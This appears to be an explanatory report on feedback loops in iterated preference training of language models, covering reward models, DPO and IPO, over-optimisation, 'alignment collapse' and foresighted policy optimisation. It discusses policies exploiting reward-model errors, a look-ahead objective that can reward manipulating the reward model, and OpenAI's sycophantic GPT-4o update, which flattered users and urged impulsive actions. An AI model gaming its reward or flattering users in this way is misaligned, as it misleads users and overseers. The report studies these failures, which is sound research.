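# Feedback loops in iterated human feedback training of language models

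## How preference training works and what changes when it is repeated

Preference training adjusts a language model using people's judgements of its outputs. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text until it can continue almost any passage plausibly, and then usually fine-tune it on example answers. Neither step teaches the model which of two plausible answers a user would prefer. So developers show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and change the model until it produces more of the preferred kind. They use comparisons because most people can recognise the better of two answers, even though nobody can write down a formula for a good one. The best-known form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveyed the documentation of six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta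 and Alibaba, and found that all six had used human comparisons at some stage.

Developers often repeat this process several times. They collect judgements on the current model's outputs, train the model on those judgements, and then collect new judgements on the new model's outputs. From the second round on, the training data depend on a model trained on the earlier data, which makes the process a feedback loop.

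The *policy* is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. A *labeler* is a person who judges responses for training. A *simulated labeler* is another model used to judge responses in place of a person.

### One prompt, two responses

Suppose the prompt $x$ asks why the sky is blue, in terms a ten-year-old would understand. The policy generates two responses, a short analogy with bouncing balls ($y$) and a longer, more exact explanation that uses the word "wavelength" ($y'$). A labeler reads both and picks $y$. This judgement is a *comparison*, and it records only which response the labeler preferred and perhaps how clearly.

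Another labeler might have picked $y'$, because people give different weights to brevity, accuracy, tone and other qualities. The weights one person applies are that *labeler's standard*. Disagreement is common. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that researchers at Anthropic agreed with the company's paid labelers on only about 63% of comparisons.

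A useful model of comparisons therefore has to deal in probabilities. Nearly everyone uses the one that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assigns each response a score $r(x,y)$ and makes the chance of winning depend on the difference between two scores:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. If $y$ scores 1.5 and $y'$ scores 0.5, the difference is 1 and $y$ should win about 73% of the time. If the scores are equal, it should win 50% of the time. Only differences matter, so adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt leaves all the predicted comparisons unchanged (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization*). The model also places all responses to a prompt on a single scale from worse to better,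 so it cannot represent circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Nobody observes the scores. Developers estimate them with a *reward model*, typically a copy of a language model whose last layer gives a single number instead of a prediction of the next word. Write $y_w$ for the winner and $y_l$ for the loser of each comparison. The reward model's loss is

$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

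averaged over all the comparisons in the data. In the example, where the labeler chose the response that already had the higher score, the loss is $-\log 0.73$, or about 0.31. Had the labeler chosen $y'$, it would have been about 1.31, and the push on the scores would have been nearly three times as strong. Training thus corrects the reward model hardest where it ranks a pair wrongly.

The resulting reward model predicts labelers' preferences only roughly. *Llama 2* (2023), the technical report on Meta's chat models, reports that the helpfulness reward model matched the labelers' choice in 81% of the pairs where they had called one response significantly better. Where they had called the difference negligible or were unsure, it matched their choice in 55% of pairs, slightly above the 50% expected by chance.

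Once the reward model exists, it stands in for the labelers. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training raises the average score, minus a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \kappa\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the *reference policy*, usually the model as it stood before this stage of training. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. It is the average, over responses generated by the policy, of the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for each response and the reference policy's. The number $\kappa$ sets the weight of the KL penalty. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops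 it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

The best policy under this objective has an exact form. Define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\kappa}\Big),$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. A line of algebra turns the objective into $\kappa \log Z(x) - \kappa\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$ and the second is at its best, zero, when $\pi = \pi^*$.

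Much of the theory of repeated training starts from this formula. Suppose the reference policy gives the two answers about the sky equal probability, and $y$ scores one point higher. The best policy then favours $y$ by 2.7 to 1 when $\kappa = 1$, by 7.4 to 1 when $\kappa = 0.5$, and by about 22,000 to 1 when $\kappa = 0.1$, so a weak penalty turns a mild preference into near certainty. But a response that the reference policy never gives keeps probability zero, however high its score.

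Actual training only approaches this optimum. Generating text means choosing discrete words, so developers cannot simply differentiate the score with respect to the policy's weights. They use reinforcement learning instead, commonly proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which samples responses and makes those that score better than expected more likely. A cruder alternative, rejection sampling, draws several responses to a prompt, keeps the one with the highest score and fine-tunes the policy on it. The penalty may also matter less than the formula suggests. Bai and colleagues set the penalty's weight to 0.001 and thought the penalty might be unnecessary. With a weight that small, how far the policy moves from its starting point presumably depends more on how long developers train it.

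### Training without a reward model

Direct methods go from the comparisons to the policy in one step. Rafailov and colleagues obtained theirs, direct preference optimisation (DPO), by reading the formula for $\pi^*$ backwards. Solved for the score, it gives

$$r(x,y) = \kappa \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \kappa \log Z(x).$$

The last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry model, where only differences count. What remains is a loss that contains the policy and no separate reward model:

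$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\kappa \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \kappa \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Training raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones, measured against the reference policy. It gives the most weight to pairs that the policy still orders wrongly.

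Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, saw a weakness here. If one response wins every comparison in the data, the DPO loss keeps falling as the policy grows more extreme, and the penalty loses its hold. Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), drops the Bradley-Terry model and works with the probability of winning itself. For each pair it takes the logarithm of the same relative probability and pulls it towards a fixed target, $1/(2\kappa)$, with a squared error. Overshooting then costs as much as falling short. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, set out the policy at which this ends:

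$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\kappa}\,\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \mu}\big[P(y \succ y')\big]\Big).$$

The new symbol $\mu$ is the distribution from which the rival responses are drawn, and changing it can change the trained policy even when preferences stay the same. Suppose the reference policy gives two responses, $a$ and $b$, equal probability, and $\kappa = 0.1$. Against weak rivals, $a$ wins 95% of the time and $b$ 98%, and the resulting policy favours $b$ by 1.35 to 1. Against strong rivals, $a$ wins 40% of the time and $b$ 60%, and the policy favours $b$ by 7.4 to 1. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) treats the IPO solution as a function of the preferences, the sampling distribution and the reference policy. When developers repeat the training, the sampling distribution and the reference policy can change in every round.

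A reward model would not have this dependence if the Bradley-Terry formula were exactly right and labelers supplied unlimited comparisons covering every possible response. Any mixture of pairs would then lead to the same scores. Real reward models learn from a limited sample of one policy's responses, which is why developers began to repeat the process.

### Why developers repeat the round

The first reward model learns from the starting policy's responses. Training then moves the policy towards the highest-scoring responses, which were rare in that data and whose scores are the least reliable. Bai and colleagues observed that their reward models became less reliable at higher scores, which they attributed to a lack of comparisons in that range. Optimisation against a fixed reward model can then lead to *over-optimisation*, where the score rises while quality by the labelers' own standard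 stalls or falls.

Direct methods have the same problem. Calandriello and colleagues point out that a policy trained on a fixed set of comparisons can come to favour responses that nobody has compared and still have a low loss.

The remedy is to have labelers compare the new responses. Comparisons between responses from the current policy are *on-policy data*, and *iterated preference training* collects new ones in each round. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) present the procedure as an algorithm in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. A slightly simplified version follows.

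Start with a fine-tuned policy $\pi_0$. Then, for each round $t = 1, 2, 3, \dots$:

1. Draw two responses to each of a set of prompts from the latest policy, $\pi_{t-1}$.
2. Have labelers compare them.
3. Combine the new comparisons with those of earlier rounds.
4. Fit a reward model $r_t$ to the combined data.
5. Choose a policy to start from and a reference policy, and train against $r_t$ under the penalty. The result is $\pi_t$.

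Developers can carry out steps 3 to 5 in different ways. They can keep all the old comparisons, a sample of them or none. They can use the newest reward model alone or average it with its predecessors. They can start each round from $\pi_0$, the latest policy or a blend of the two. Direct methods skip step 4 and use the comparisons themselves in step 5. Training with very short rounds is called *online*, though the field uses the word loosely. Bai and colleagues applied it to weekly rounds in which they trained a new model each time.

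The penalty's effect over repeated rounds depends on the choice of reference policy. If the reference stays at $\pi_0$, the penalty limits the total distance the policy can travel over all rounds. If developers replace it with the latest policy each round, the penalty limits only the size of each step. In that case, if the scores never change and each round reaches its optimum, the formula for $\pi^*$ multiplies in the same factor every round. After $t$ rounds, the policy is the one that a single round with penalty $\kappa/t$ would have produced. The odds of 2.7 to 1 for the bouncing balls become 20 to 1 after three rounds, even though no labeler has expressed a stronger preference.

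Iteration is nearly as old as preference training for language models. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the method, traces it to work on summarisation by Stiennon and colleagues in 2020. Bai and colleagues then iterated on a regular schedule. Their labelers chatted with a model that offered two responses at each turn, and chose the more helpful one. The researchers first gathered about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons using a model without preference training. They gathered another 52,000 using a model that generated several candidate responses, typically 16, and used an early reward model to pick among them. In the last phase, which took about five weeks, they retrained the reward model and the policy roughly every week, had labelers chat with the new policies, and collected 22,000 more comparisons. They kept several versions of the policy in use at once because reinforcement learning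 tends to make a policy's responses more alike.

Bai and colleagues trained two policies on equal amounts of data to check whether fresh comparisons helped, rather than just more comparisons. One policy used only first-phase comparisons, and the other used an even mixture from all three phases. Labelers clearly preferred the second. However, the group of labelers had changed during the project, and the researchers suspected that the labelers' quality had improved, which could account for part of the gain.

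Meta worked on a larger scale, collecting more than 1.4 million comparisons for *Llama 2* in weekly batches. For each comparison, a labeler wrote a prompt and chose between responses from two variants of the model. Meta's developers gave much the same reason as Anthropic's for needing fresh comparisons. Each improvement in the chat model changed the kind of text it wrote, and a reward model that had not been trained on such text could quickly lose accuracy. They trained five successive versions of the chat model. They trained the third only on responses generated by the second, and it was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems. After that, they added the best responses from all previous rounds to the training data.

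### Who does the judging now

Some developers still have people compare outputs in rounds. The fullest recent account, again from Meta, is *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes 15 generations of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After each version, the researchers sampled conversations from internal testers and, once the product was public, from its users. Trained annotators then ranked alternative responses by how engaging they were, and Bradley-Terry reward models fitted to those rankings supplied the main training signal. Users' behaviour played a smaller part. The researchers tried five signals, including emoji reactions and written feedback, and found such data noisy. They relied on two, a thumbs-up and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes, to help select examples for fine-tuning.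 The reference policy was a moving average of earlier checkpoints, so it lagged behind the policy being trained.

A second, much faster loop runs inside each of these rounds. While annotators work on one batch of responses, or between batches, the reward model can score new responses from the changing policy without any person seeing them. Some developers have described only this inner loop. According to Chalkidis, Alibaba trained its Qwen 2 models first on a ready-made set of comparisons and then in an "online" stage, in which a reward model picked the best and worst of the policy's latest responses and paired them for DPO. Because the reward model was fixed, its judgements could not have reflected any later change in people's preferences.

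Data vendors also deliver human comparisons in repeated batches. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which includes material up to 2026, describes a typical contract as six weeks of weekly deliveries. The first weeks are spent calibrating the instructions, and buyers hope to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. A small contract costs around half a million dollars, so many teams that are new to the method instead use judgements by another language model or a reward model that somebody else has trained. Some tasks don't require a subjective judgement, because a program can check whether a mathematical answer is correct or whether every sentence of a poem begins with the letter g. The response that passes is then marked as the preferred one in the pair.

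It is harder to establish what the leading laboratories do. Chalkidis found that nearly all the detail about labelers and comparisons comes from reports published in 2022 and 2023, while later ones concentrate on benchmarks and new capabilities. Anthropic states in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that it still engages paid workers for "preference selection", but gives no schedule. OpenAI lists material from users, human trainers and researchers among the training data for GPT-5.6. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) also lists users' interactions with ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, synthetic data from GPT-5.4, 5.5 and 5.6, and data that vendors and experienced professionals create. None of this is evidence of weekly rounds, but workers who select outputs for a company that keeps releasing models are probably not looking only at old ones. Lambert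 writes that the balance between human and AI judgements in the latest models is unknown.

The feedback loop through human judgement is well documented for Anthropic in 2022, for Meta in 2023 and for Meta's social chat models up to 2025, and it is a reasonable guess that it exists at other developers. The reuse of model outputs as training material is more widely documented. OpenAI alone lists both text from older models and users' exchanges with its products among its training material.

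### Three routes by which outputs return

A policy's outputs can influence what it later learns or does in three ways. Two work through training and change the model's weights, while the third works at run time without changing them.

In the first route, the policy determines *which responses labelers compare*. This happened on two time scales in the interface that Bai and colleagues used. Each pair of responses came from a recent policy, so retraining changed the responses labelers could choose between. Within a conversation, the response a labeler picked became part of the prompt for the next pair.

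The second route is a change in *how labelers judge*. A person who has read thousands of model outputs may come to expect different things of an answer, which this report calls *standard drift*. Bai and colleagues briefly raised this possibility when discussing why the gaps between models in one of their tests were narrower than in an earlier study. They thought the main reason was a change in how the models generated text, but they also listed "changes in crowdworker expectations", since the labelers had by then been working mostly with better models.

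The third route is *the model's context*, the text available to a model when it responds. Outputs can return there with reactions from a user, a program or a grader. Anthropic deliberately built such a loop when it tested Claude Opus 5 on designing RNA sequences. In one condition, the model received eight reports that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, had written about its own attempts at the task, each with its score, and was told to improve on them.

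## When fresh comparisons repair the reward model and when they entrench its errors

If labelers never change how they judge, the policy influences its own training only through the responses they compare. Developers repeat the round in the hope that each new batch of comparisons will correct the reward model's errors. In the experiments of Wolf and colleagues, over-optimisation shrank from one round to the next. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that the same loop can preserve the reward model's errors. These findings are largely compatible because self-correction depends on conditions that the two sets of experiments met to very different degrees.

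### The case for self-correction

A reward model's errors matter most at the top of its scale, because training favours high-scoring responses whether or not those scores are accurate. Suppose eight responses to a prompt are equally good, and the reward model's errors are independent with a standard deviation of one point. On average the reward model scores the eight correctly, but it overrates the highest-scoring one by about 1.4 points. With a hundred equally good responses, it overrates the highest-scoring one by about 2.5 points.

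The same selection gives repeated training its chance to correct itself. The argument has four premises:

1. Training moves the policy towards responses that the reward model overrates.
2. Labelers then compare responses from the new policy, so comparisons accumulate where the overrating is.
3. The labelers' choices are right, in the sense that they reflect the standard the developers want the policy to meet.
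4. The reward model can represent those choices without losing what it learned from earlier ones.

Suppose a reward model scores a confident tone two points above a plain one, although labelers are indifferent. It predicts that the confident answer wins 88% of the time. With a penalty weight of $\kappa = 1$, the best policy favours that answer by 7.4 to 1. In the next round, labelers see many confident answers and choose them over plain ones only half the time. These comparisons close the gap between the two scores, so the next policy earns no extra reward for a confident tone.

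Fresh comparisons can repair the reward model even when labelers disagree. The Bradley-Terry model predicts how often a response wins, so ordinary disagreement only increases the number of comparisons needed. A systematic gap between what labelers choose and what developers want is much worse, because more data of the same kind would reproduce it.

The argument also covers only responses that the reward model scores too high, which on-policy data are good at exposing. If the reward model scores a response three points too low, the response becomes about twenty times rarer, relative to a correctly scored one, at $\kappa = 1$. Labelers then seldom see it, so the error can last for a long time.

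### Why the mixture of comparisons need not matter

Each new policy changes how often labelers compare any two responses, but under ideal conditions this does not change the scores that the reward model learns. To see why, fix a prompt, and let $m(y,y')$ be the share of comparisons that set $y$ against $y'$. With unlimited data, the reward model's loss becomes

$$L(r) = -\sum_{y,y'} m(y,y')\,\Big[P(y \succ y')\log q(y,y') + \big(1-P(y \succ y')\big)\log\big(1-q(y,y')\big)\Big],$$

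where $q(y,y') = \sigma(r(y)-r(y'))$ is the predicted chance that $y$ wins. Each term concerns a single pair. Taken alone, it is smallest when the prediction equals the true win rate, $q = P$, whatever the value of $m$. If some set of scores achieves $q = P$ for every pair at once, those scores minimise every term, and therefore the sum, for any positive weights. Making one response a thousand times more common makes some terms count more, but it does not move the minimum.

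Enough pairs must have positive weight to link all the responses together, or the scores of unconnected groups could shift freely relative to each other. The formula for the best policy seems to guarantee this, because it never reduces a response's probability from positive to zero. The argument also requires unlimited data, a reward model that can give any response any score, and preferences that fit the Bradley-Terry formula.

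**Preferences that do not fit one scale.** Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, worked out what the reward model learns when no set of scores reproduces all the win rates. If both responses in each pair come from a policy $\pi$, the best fit satisfies

$$\sum_{y'} \pi(y')\,P(y \succ y') \;=\; \sum_{y'} \pi(y')\,\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big)$$

for every response $y$ that the policy gives. The reward model gets each response's average win rate against the policy right, but it can be wrong about particular pairs. They also proved that wherever it is wrong about a pair, some other policy over the same responses would lead to a different score difference for that pair.

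Group preferences can form a cycle even when every labeler is consistent. Suppose one labeler ranks three responses A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. As a group they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two to one. If the policy produces A and B 45% of the time each and C 10%, the best-fitting scores predict that A beats B 62% of the time, close to the true 67%. If the policy produces C 80% of the time and the others 10% each, the scores predict that A beats B only 28% of the time. Most comparisons now involve C, which usually loses to B and beats A, so B gets a higher score than A. The ranking of A and B has reversed although no labeler has changed their mind, and over many rounds such reversals can make training cycle.

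Limited data leaves errors in the reward model's scores. When labelers compare two nearly equal responses $n$ times, the estimated score difference has a standard error of about $2/\sqrt{n}$, which is a full point after four comparisons and 0.2 points after a hundred. A weak penalty magnifies the remaining error. At $\kappa = 0.1$, an error of 0.2 points changes the policy's odds by a factor of 7.4. A response with a probability of one in a million will almost certainly not appear in a batch of a thousand comparisons, so its positive probability does not help in practice. Nath, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning*, point out that when sampling is skewed, the scores of common responses can be accurate while only the rarely compared response is scored wrongly. Near-ties are also common. In about 17% of the pairs they examined from UltraFeedback,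 a public preference dataset, the two responses had equal scores.

**Limited capacity.** A reward model that cannot fit every pair must accept errors on some to reduce errors on others, and the weights $m$ determine which errors it accepts. Suppose labelers like answers of about 200 words, and the reward model has a single coefficient on length. Comparisons among short answers make the coefficient positive, and comparisons among long answers make it negative. In both cases the coefficient is the best fit to correct labels, but it misranks answers in the other range. Such a reward model loses its fit to the old comparisons whenever the new data outweigh them.

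### Four rounds with a simulated labeler

Wolf and colleagues measured how far repetition helps when data and capacity are limited. Their policy was Pythia-410m, a language model with 410 million parameters, which they had first fine-tuned to follow instructions. A reward model with 7 billion parameters acted as the simulated labeler, and its scores defined quality throughout. The reward models they trained to imitate its judgements were far smaller, with 70 million or 160 million parameters.

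Each of the four rounds added 1,000 comparisons. The researchers trained every reward model from the same starting checkpoint, then ran 6,000 steps of PPO against it with a very weak penalty of $\kappa = 0.0001$. They tracked the reward model's score and the simulated labeler's score on 2,000 instructions held out from training. They repeated nearly every configuration with eight random seeds.

After a single round, the simulated labeler's score dropped below zero once the policy's KL divergence from the starting policy passed about 200. After four rounds, policies that started afresh each round kept a positive score at similar distances, and the gap between the reward model's score and the labeler's had narrowed.

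How well this worked depended on three design choices, the most important being what to do with old comparisons. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds did best, most clearly at divergences between 50 and 200. Using only the newest batch still improved greatly on the first round. Both batches contained 1,000 comparisons, so the gain must have come from where the comparisons were drawn from, not from how many there were. A sample drawn from all rounds, but no larger than one batch, did only slightly better than the newest batch, so the further advantage of pooling probably comes more from the larger amount of data than from the variety of policies that produced it.

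The researchers also tried to carry information forward by averaging the scores of all the reward models so far, taking the lowest score, or averaging the models' weights. With 70-million-parameter reward models, none of these methods clearly beat using the newest one. With 160 million parameters, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both improved a good deal, and by the fourth round they performed nearly as well as pooling the data.

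The remaining choice was where to start each round's policy, and the original fine-tuned policy was the most robust option. A policy that instead continued from the latest round over-optimised in the first two rounds and did not recover. Its average score from the simulated labeler stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four, partly because its responses had lost variety. With the same data strategy but a fresh start, the policy improved in every round. Better comparisons can therefore repair the reward model while leaving the policy stuck with what it learned from the earlier one. Starting from a blend of the original and latest policies gave steady improvement but could not rescue the worst runs.

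For most methods, the gains flattened after about three rounds, and every configuration still showed some over-optimisation after four. Part of the problem was not visible in average scores. The full distribution of the reward model's scores diverged again from the simulated labeler's as the policy moved far from its starting point, most rapidly in the first round.

The conditions in this experiment were favourable. The simulated labeler gave each response a single score by a fixed standard, so its preferences could not be circular or drift over time, and its labels were correct by definition. Under these conditions, fresh data largely, but not completely, overcame the limitations of small samples and a small reward model.

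### How training can preserve an error

Ordinary training improves the policy as if the reward model were fixed, even though the next round will change that model. Gauthier and colleagues work out what this assumption omits.

Let $\theta$ stand for the policy's parameters and $\phi$ for the reward model's. Let $J(\theta,\phi)$ be the usual objective, the average score minus the KL penalty, and $L(\theta,\phi)$ the reward model's loss on data that the policy generates. Retraining the reward model until it stops improving gives $\phi^*(\theta)$, the best fit to this policy's data. Looking one step ahead means maximising the score *after* retraining:

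$$F(\theta) = J\big(\theta, \phi^*(\theta)\big).$$

By the chain rule, its gradient has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta F \;=\; \underbrace{\nabla_\theta J}_{\text{ordinary policy gradient}} \;+\; \underbrace{\Big(\frac{\partial \phi^*}{\partial \theta}\Big)^{\!\top} \nabla_\phi J}_{\text{effect on the next reward model}}.$$

PPO and similar methods use only the first part. To calculate the second, start from the fact that the loss is flat at the best fit, $\nabla_\phi L = 0$. This must still hold after a small change in the policy, and differentiating the condition gives

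$$\frac{\partial \phi^*}{\partial \theta} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla^2_{\phi\theta} L, \qquad H = \nabla^2_{\phi\phi} L.$$

The matrix $H$ describes how the loss curves around its minimum. The derivation assumes the loss is strongly convex, meaning it is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Otherwise $H$ may have no inverse and the best fit may not be unique.

The extra part of the gradient works like a bonus or deduction on each response. The ordinary method would give the same result as looking ahead if it used the adjusted reward

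$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) + \big\langle \bar g,\; -H^{-1}\nabla_\phi \ell(x,y) \big\rangle.$$

Here $\ell(x,y)$ is the reward model's loss on one response, and $-H^{-1}\nabla_\phi \ell$ is the direction its parameters would move if that response became slightly more common in the data. The vector $\bar g$ is the direction that raises the policy's average score. The adjustment is positive when giving a response more often would lead the reward model to score the policy higher.

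A simplified version is easier to read. Suppose labelers give each response a numerical rating $U(x,y)$ instead of comparing pairs, and the reward model learns these ratings by squared error. Gauthier and colleagues replace $H$ with the identity matrix and $\bar g$ with the gradient of the response's own score. The adjustment becomes

$$-\big(r(x,y)-U(x,y)\big)\,\big\|\nabla_\phi r(x,y)\big\|^2.$$

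An overrated response loses points and an underrated one gains them, and the adjustment is larger where retraining would change the score more easily.

Training a policy to maximise its score after the reward model is retrained can produce better answers or better manipulation of the reward model. With ratings, the policy cannot gain from being overrated if the reward model includes an adjustable constant that is set only by fitting the ratings. The best fit then has zero average error on the policy's own responses, so the average score after retraining equals the true average rating. With comparisons, the constant cancels and this guarantee is lost. Maximising the future score can also favour responses that push the reward model towards overestimating them. The safety of this approach depends on how well the reward model can fit what labelers really think.

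### Alignment collapse and the proposed correction

When training ignores the extra term, the policy can move towards responses that the reward model overrates, and retraining on those responses may fail to correct the error or even strengthen it. Gauthier and colleagues call this *alignment collapse*. Their informal description also allows for a milder version, in which retraining corrects the error but the policy has by then found other overrated responses.

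The clearest case is one that they solve exactly. A response is a list of numbers $y$, and the reward model is linear, $r(y) = w^\top y$. A cost of $\tfrac{\kappa}{2}\|y\|^2$ plays the part of the KL penalty, so the policy's best response is $y = w/\kappa$. The reward model then learns the true rating of that one response by taking a small step of size $s$:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w + s\,\big(U(y) - w^\top y\big)\,y.$$

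Since $y$ is a multiple of $w$, the correction is too, so retraining can change the length of $w$ but not its direction. If $w$ starts out pointing slightly away from what people want, that error remains.

Apart from a small effect of regularisation, the process settles where $U(y) = w^\top y$. There the reward model scores the policy's response correctly and retraining changes nothing, so this is a stable point of the kind studied in performative prediction. The response is still worse than others the policy could give. Every label was correct, but because this policy always gives a single response, the data never included a response that would have revealed the error. A policy that kept some variety in its responses would supply some evidence about other directions.

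The proposed remedy, *foresighted policy optimisation*, adds the missing adjustment to the reward with a tunable weight. The exact adjustment requires inverting a matrix with as many rows as the reward model has parameters, which is impractical for a large model. The simplified adjustment requires the true rating, which is unknown for a response nobody has judged. The researchers therefore estimate it from the change in the response's score between the last two versions of the reward model. If retraining has just lowered the score, the reward model was probably overrating the response and may still be. For comparisons, they similarly use the change in the predicted score difference.

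The researchers first tested the simplified version, with access to the true ratings, in a simulation where responses had ten dimensions and the reward model was a small neural network. Each of the 4,000 rounds added five new responses, and the reward model learned from the 50 most recent. Ordinary training approached the best response and then drifted away from it, while the corrected version reached it. The strong convexity assumption failed at all 81 points where they checked it. The simplified correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as the one using the full matrix, which supports the approximation but doesn't make the theorem apply.

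The language-model test used Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta. In each of 500 iterations, the policy wrote eight short responses to one prompt, and the procedure selected one and trained the policy to imitate it. Ordinary training selected the response with the highest reward-model score, while the corrected versions added the adjustment before selecting. A simulated labeler then compared the selected response with a reference response, and the reward model learned from the result.

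Another model, Qwen3.5-9B, then judged the trained policies' answers to the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The version with access to the simulated labeler's preferences beat ordinary training 440 times and lost 256 times, a 63.2% win rate excluding ties. The version that had to estimate the adjustment won 242 times, lost 201 times, and tied 374 times, a 54.6% win rate excluding ties. A one-sided test gave a p-value of 0.029 for the second result, so the two-sided p-value would be slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold.

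This is weak evidence that the correction would help in practice. Each method had only one training run. The simulated labeler was a frozen copy of the original Llama model that rated each response by how probable it found the text. "True preference" therefore meant something close to "what the original model would have written", whereas the final judge assessed truthfulness. The researchers compared the trained policies only with each other, so the winner may have improved or may just have deteriorated less. When selecting responses, the 63.2% version also had information about the labeler's preferences that ordinary training lacked, which could account for part of its lead. Some of its answers were evasive, which may have helped because the judge's instructions penalised confident falsehoods. For example, it declined to say what percentage of the brain people use. The result suggests that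 accounting for retraining can help, but it does not show that ordinary training had collapsed.

### Why the two studies point in different directions

The setups differed in almost every respect that the argument for self-correction depends on.

| | Wolf and colleagues, best configuration | Gauthier and colleagues, language-model test |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Trained afresh each round | Only the final layer trained, in small steps |
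| Comparisons | 1,000 per round, all kept | One per iteration, used once |
| Policy | Back to the original each round | Continues from its latest state |
| Length | 4 rounds | 500 iterations |

Gauthier and colleagues returned to their ten-dimensional simulation to test which of these differences matter. Enlarging the reward model's two layers from 32 units each to 256 largely eliminated the collapse under ordinary training. Keeping 1, 50 or 500 responses in memory did not consistently prevent collapse, but when the reward model kept training on all the data collected so far, ordinary training came close to the best response without any correction.

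The reweighting argument explains why these two changes help. A larger reward model can fit the new comparisons while still fitting the old ones. A complete history keeps some weight on every earlier comparison, so correcting a new error does not bring back an old one. The agreement also covers what works badly, since Wolf and colleagues got their worst results by continuing with the latest policy, as Gauthier and colleagues did in their experiments.

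Alignment collapse therefore looks like an avoidable hazard of training in rounds, one that mainly affects small reward models trained only on recent comparisons. Developers who keep their old comparisons and retrain a large reward model have less reason to worry about it. However, nobody has compared these designs at the scale of a commercial model or with human labelers, and a reward model large enough for a ten-dimensional toy problem may still be too small to capture everything people care about in an answer.

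### Traits that accompany quality

Even a large reward model trained on the complete history of comparisons can learn to reward the wrong feature, because a comparison records which response the labeler preferred but not why. Suppose the current policy's careful answers also tend to open with a compliment. Labelers choose these answers for their care, but the data would look the same if labelers had chosen them for the compliment.

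Suppose the reward model scores an answer as $r = w_q q + w_t t$, where $q$ is 1 for a careful answer and 0 for a careless one, and $t$ is 1 if the answer contains a compliment and 0 otherwise. If care and compliments always occur together, the comparisons determine only the sum $w_q + w_t$. If that sum is 2, the reward model can divide the 2 points between them in any way and fit the data equally well. Regularisation that penalises the sum of the squared weights gives each a weight of 1. A careless answer with a compliment then scores one point more than a careless answer without one, so training encourages compliments in every answer.

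Fresh comparisons can correct a reward model that wrongly credits compliments, but only in combination with the old ones. Once every answer contains a compliment, new pairs differ only in care, and labelers' choices show that care alone is worth 2 points. A reward model trained only on these pairs would learn nothing about compliments, since both responses have one. But the earlier data required the weights on care and compliments to add up to 2, so the old and new data together imply that a compliment is worth nothing.

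The task is harder for real reward models because they have no ready-made measure of care, and a compliment is much easier to detect. Pairs that differ in the trait but not in quality would directly separate the effects of the two, but a policy that always shows the trait no longer produces such pairs, so developers would have to get them from an older policy or write them. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) found that preference training amplified a trait that accompanied quality, even though their simulated labeler did not prefer the trait itself. They also found that later rounds suppressed the trait but reduced the quality gains.

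### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

The best-documented failure of this kind in a widely used product involved feedback from real people. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Willison (2025), commenting on that account, notes that ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o had already gone through several major updates, so this was one round in a series.

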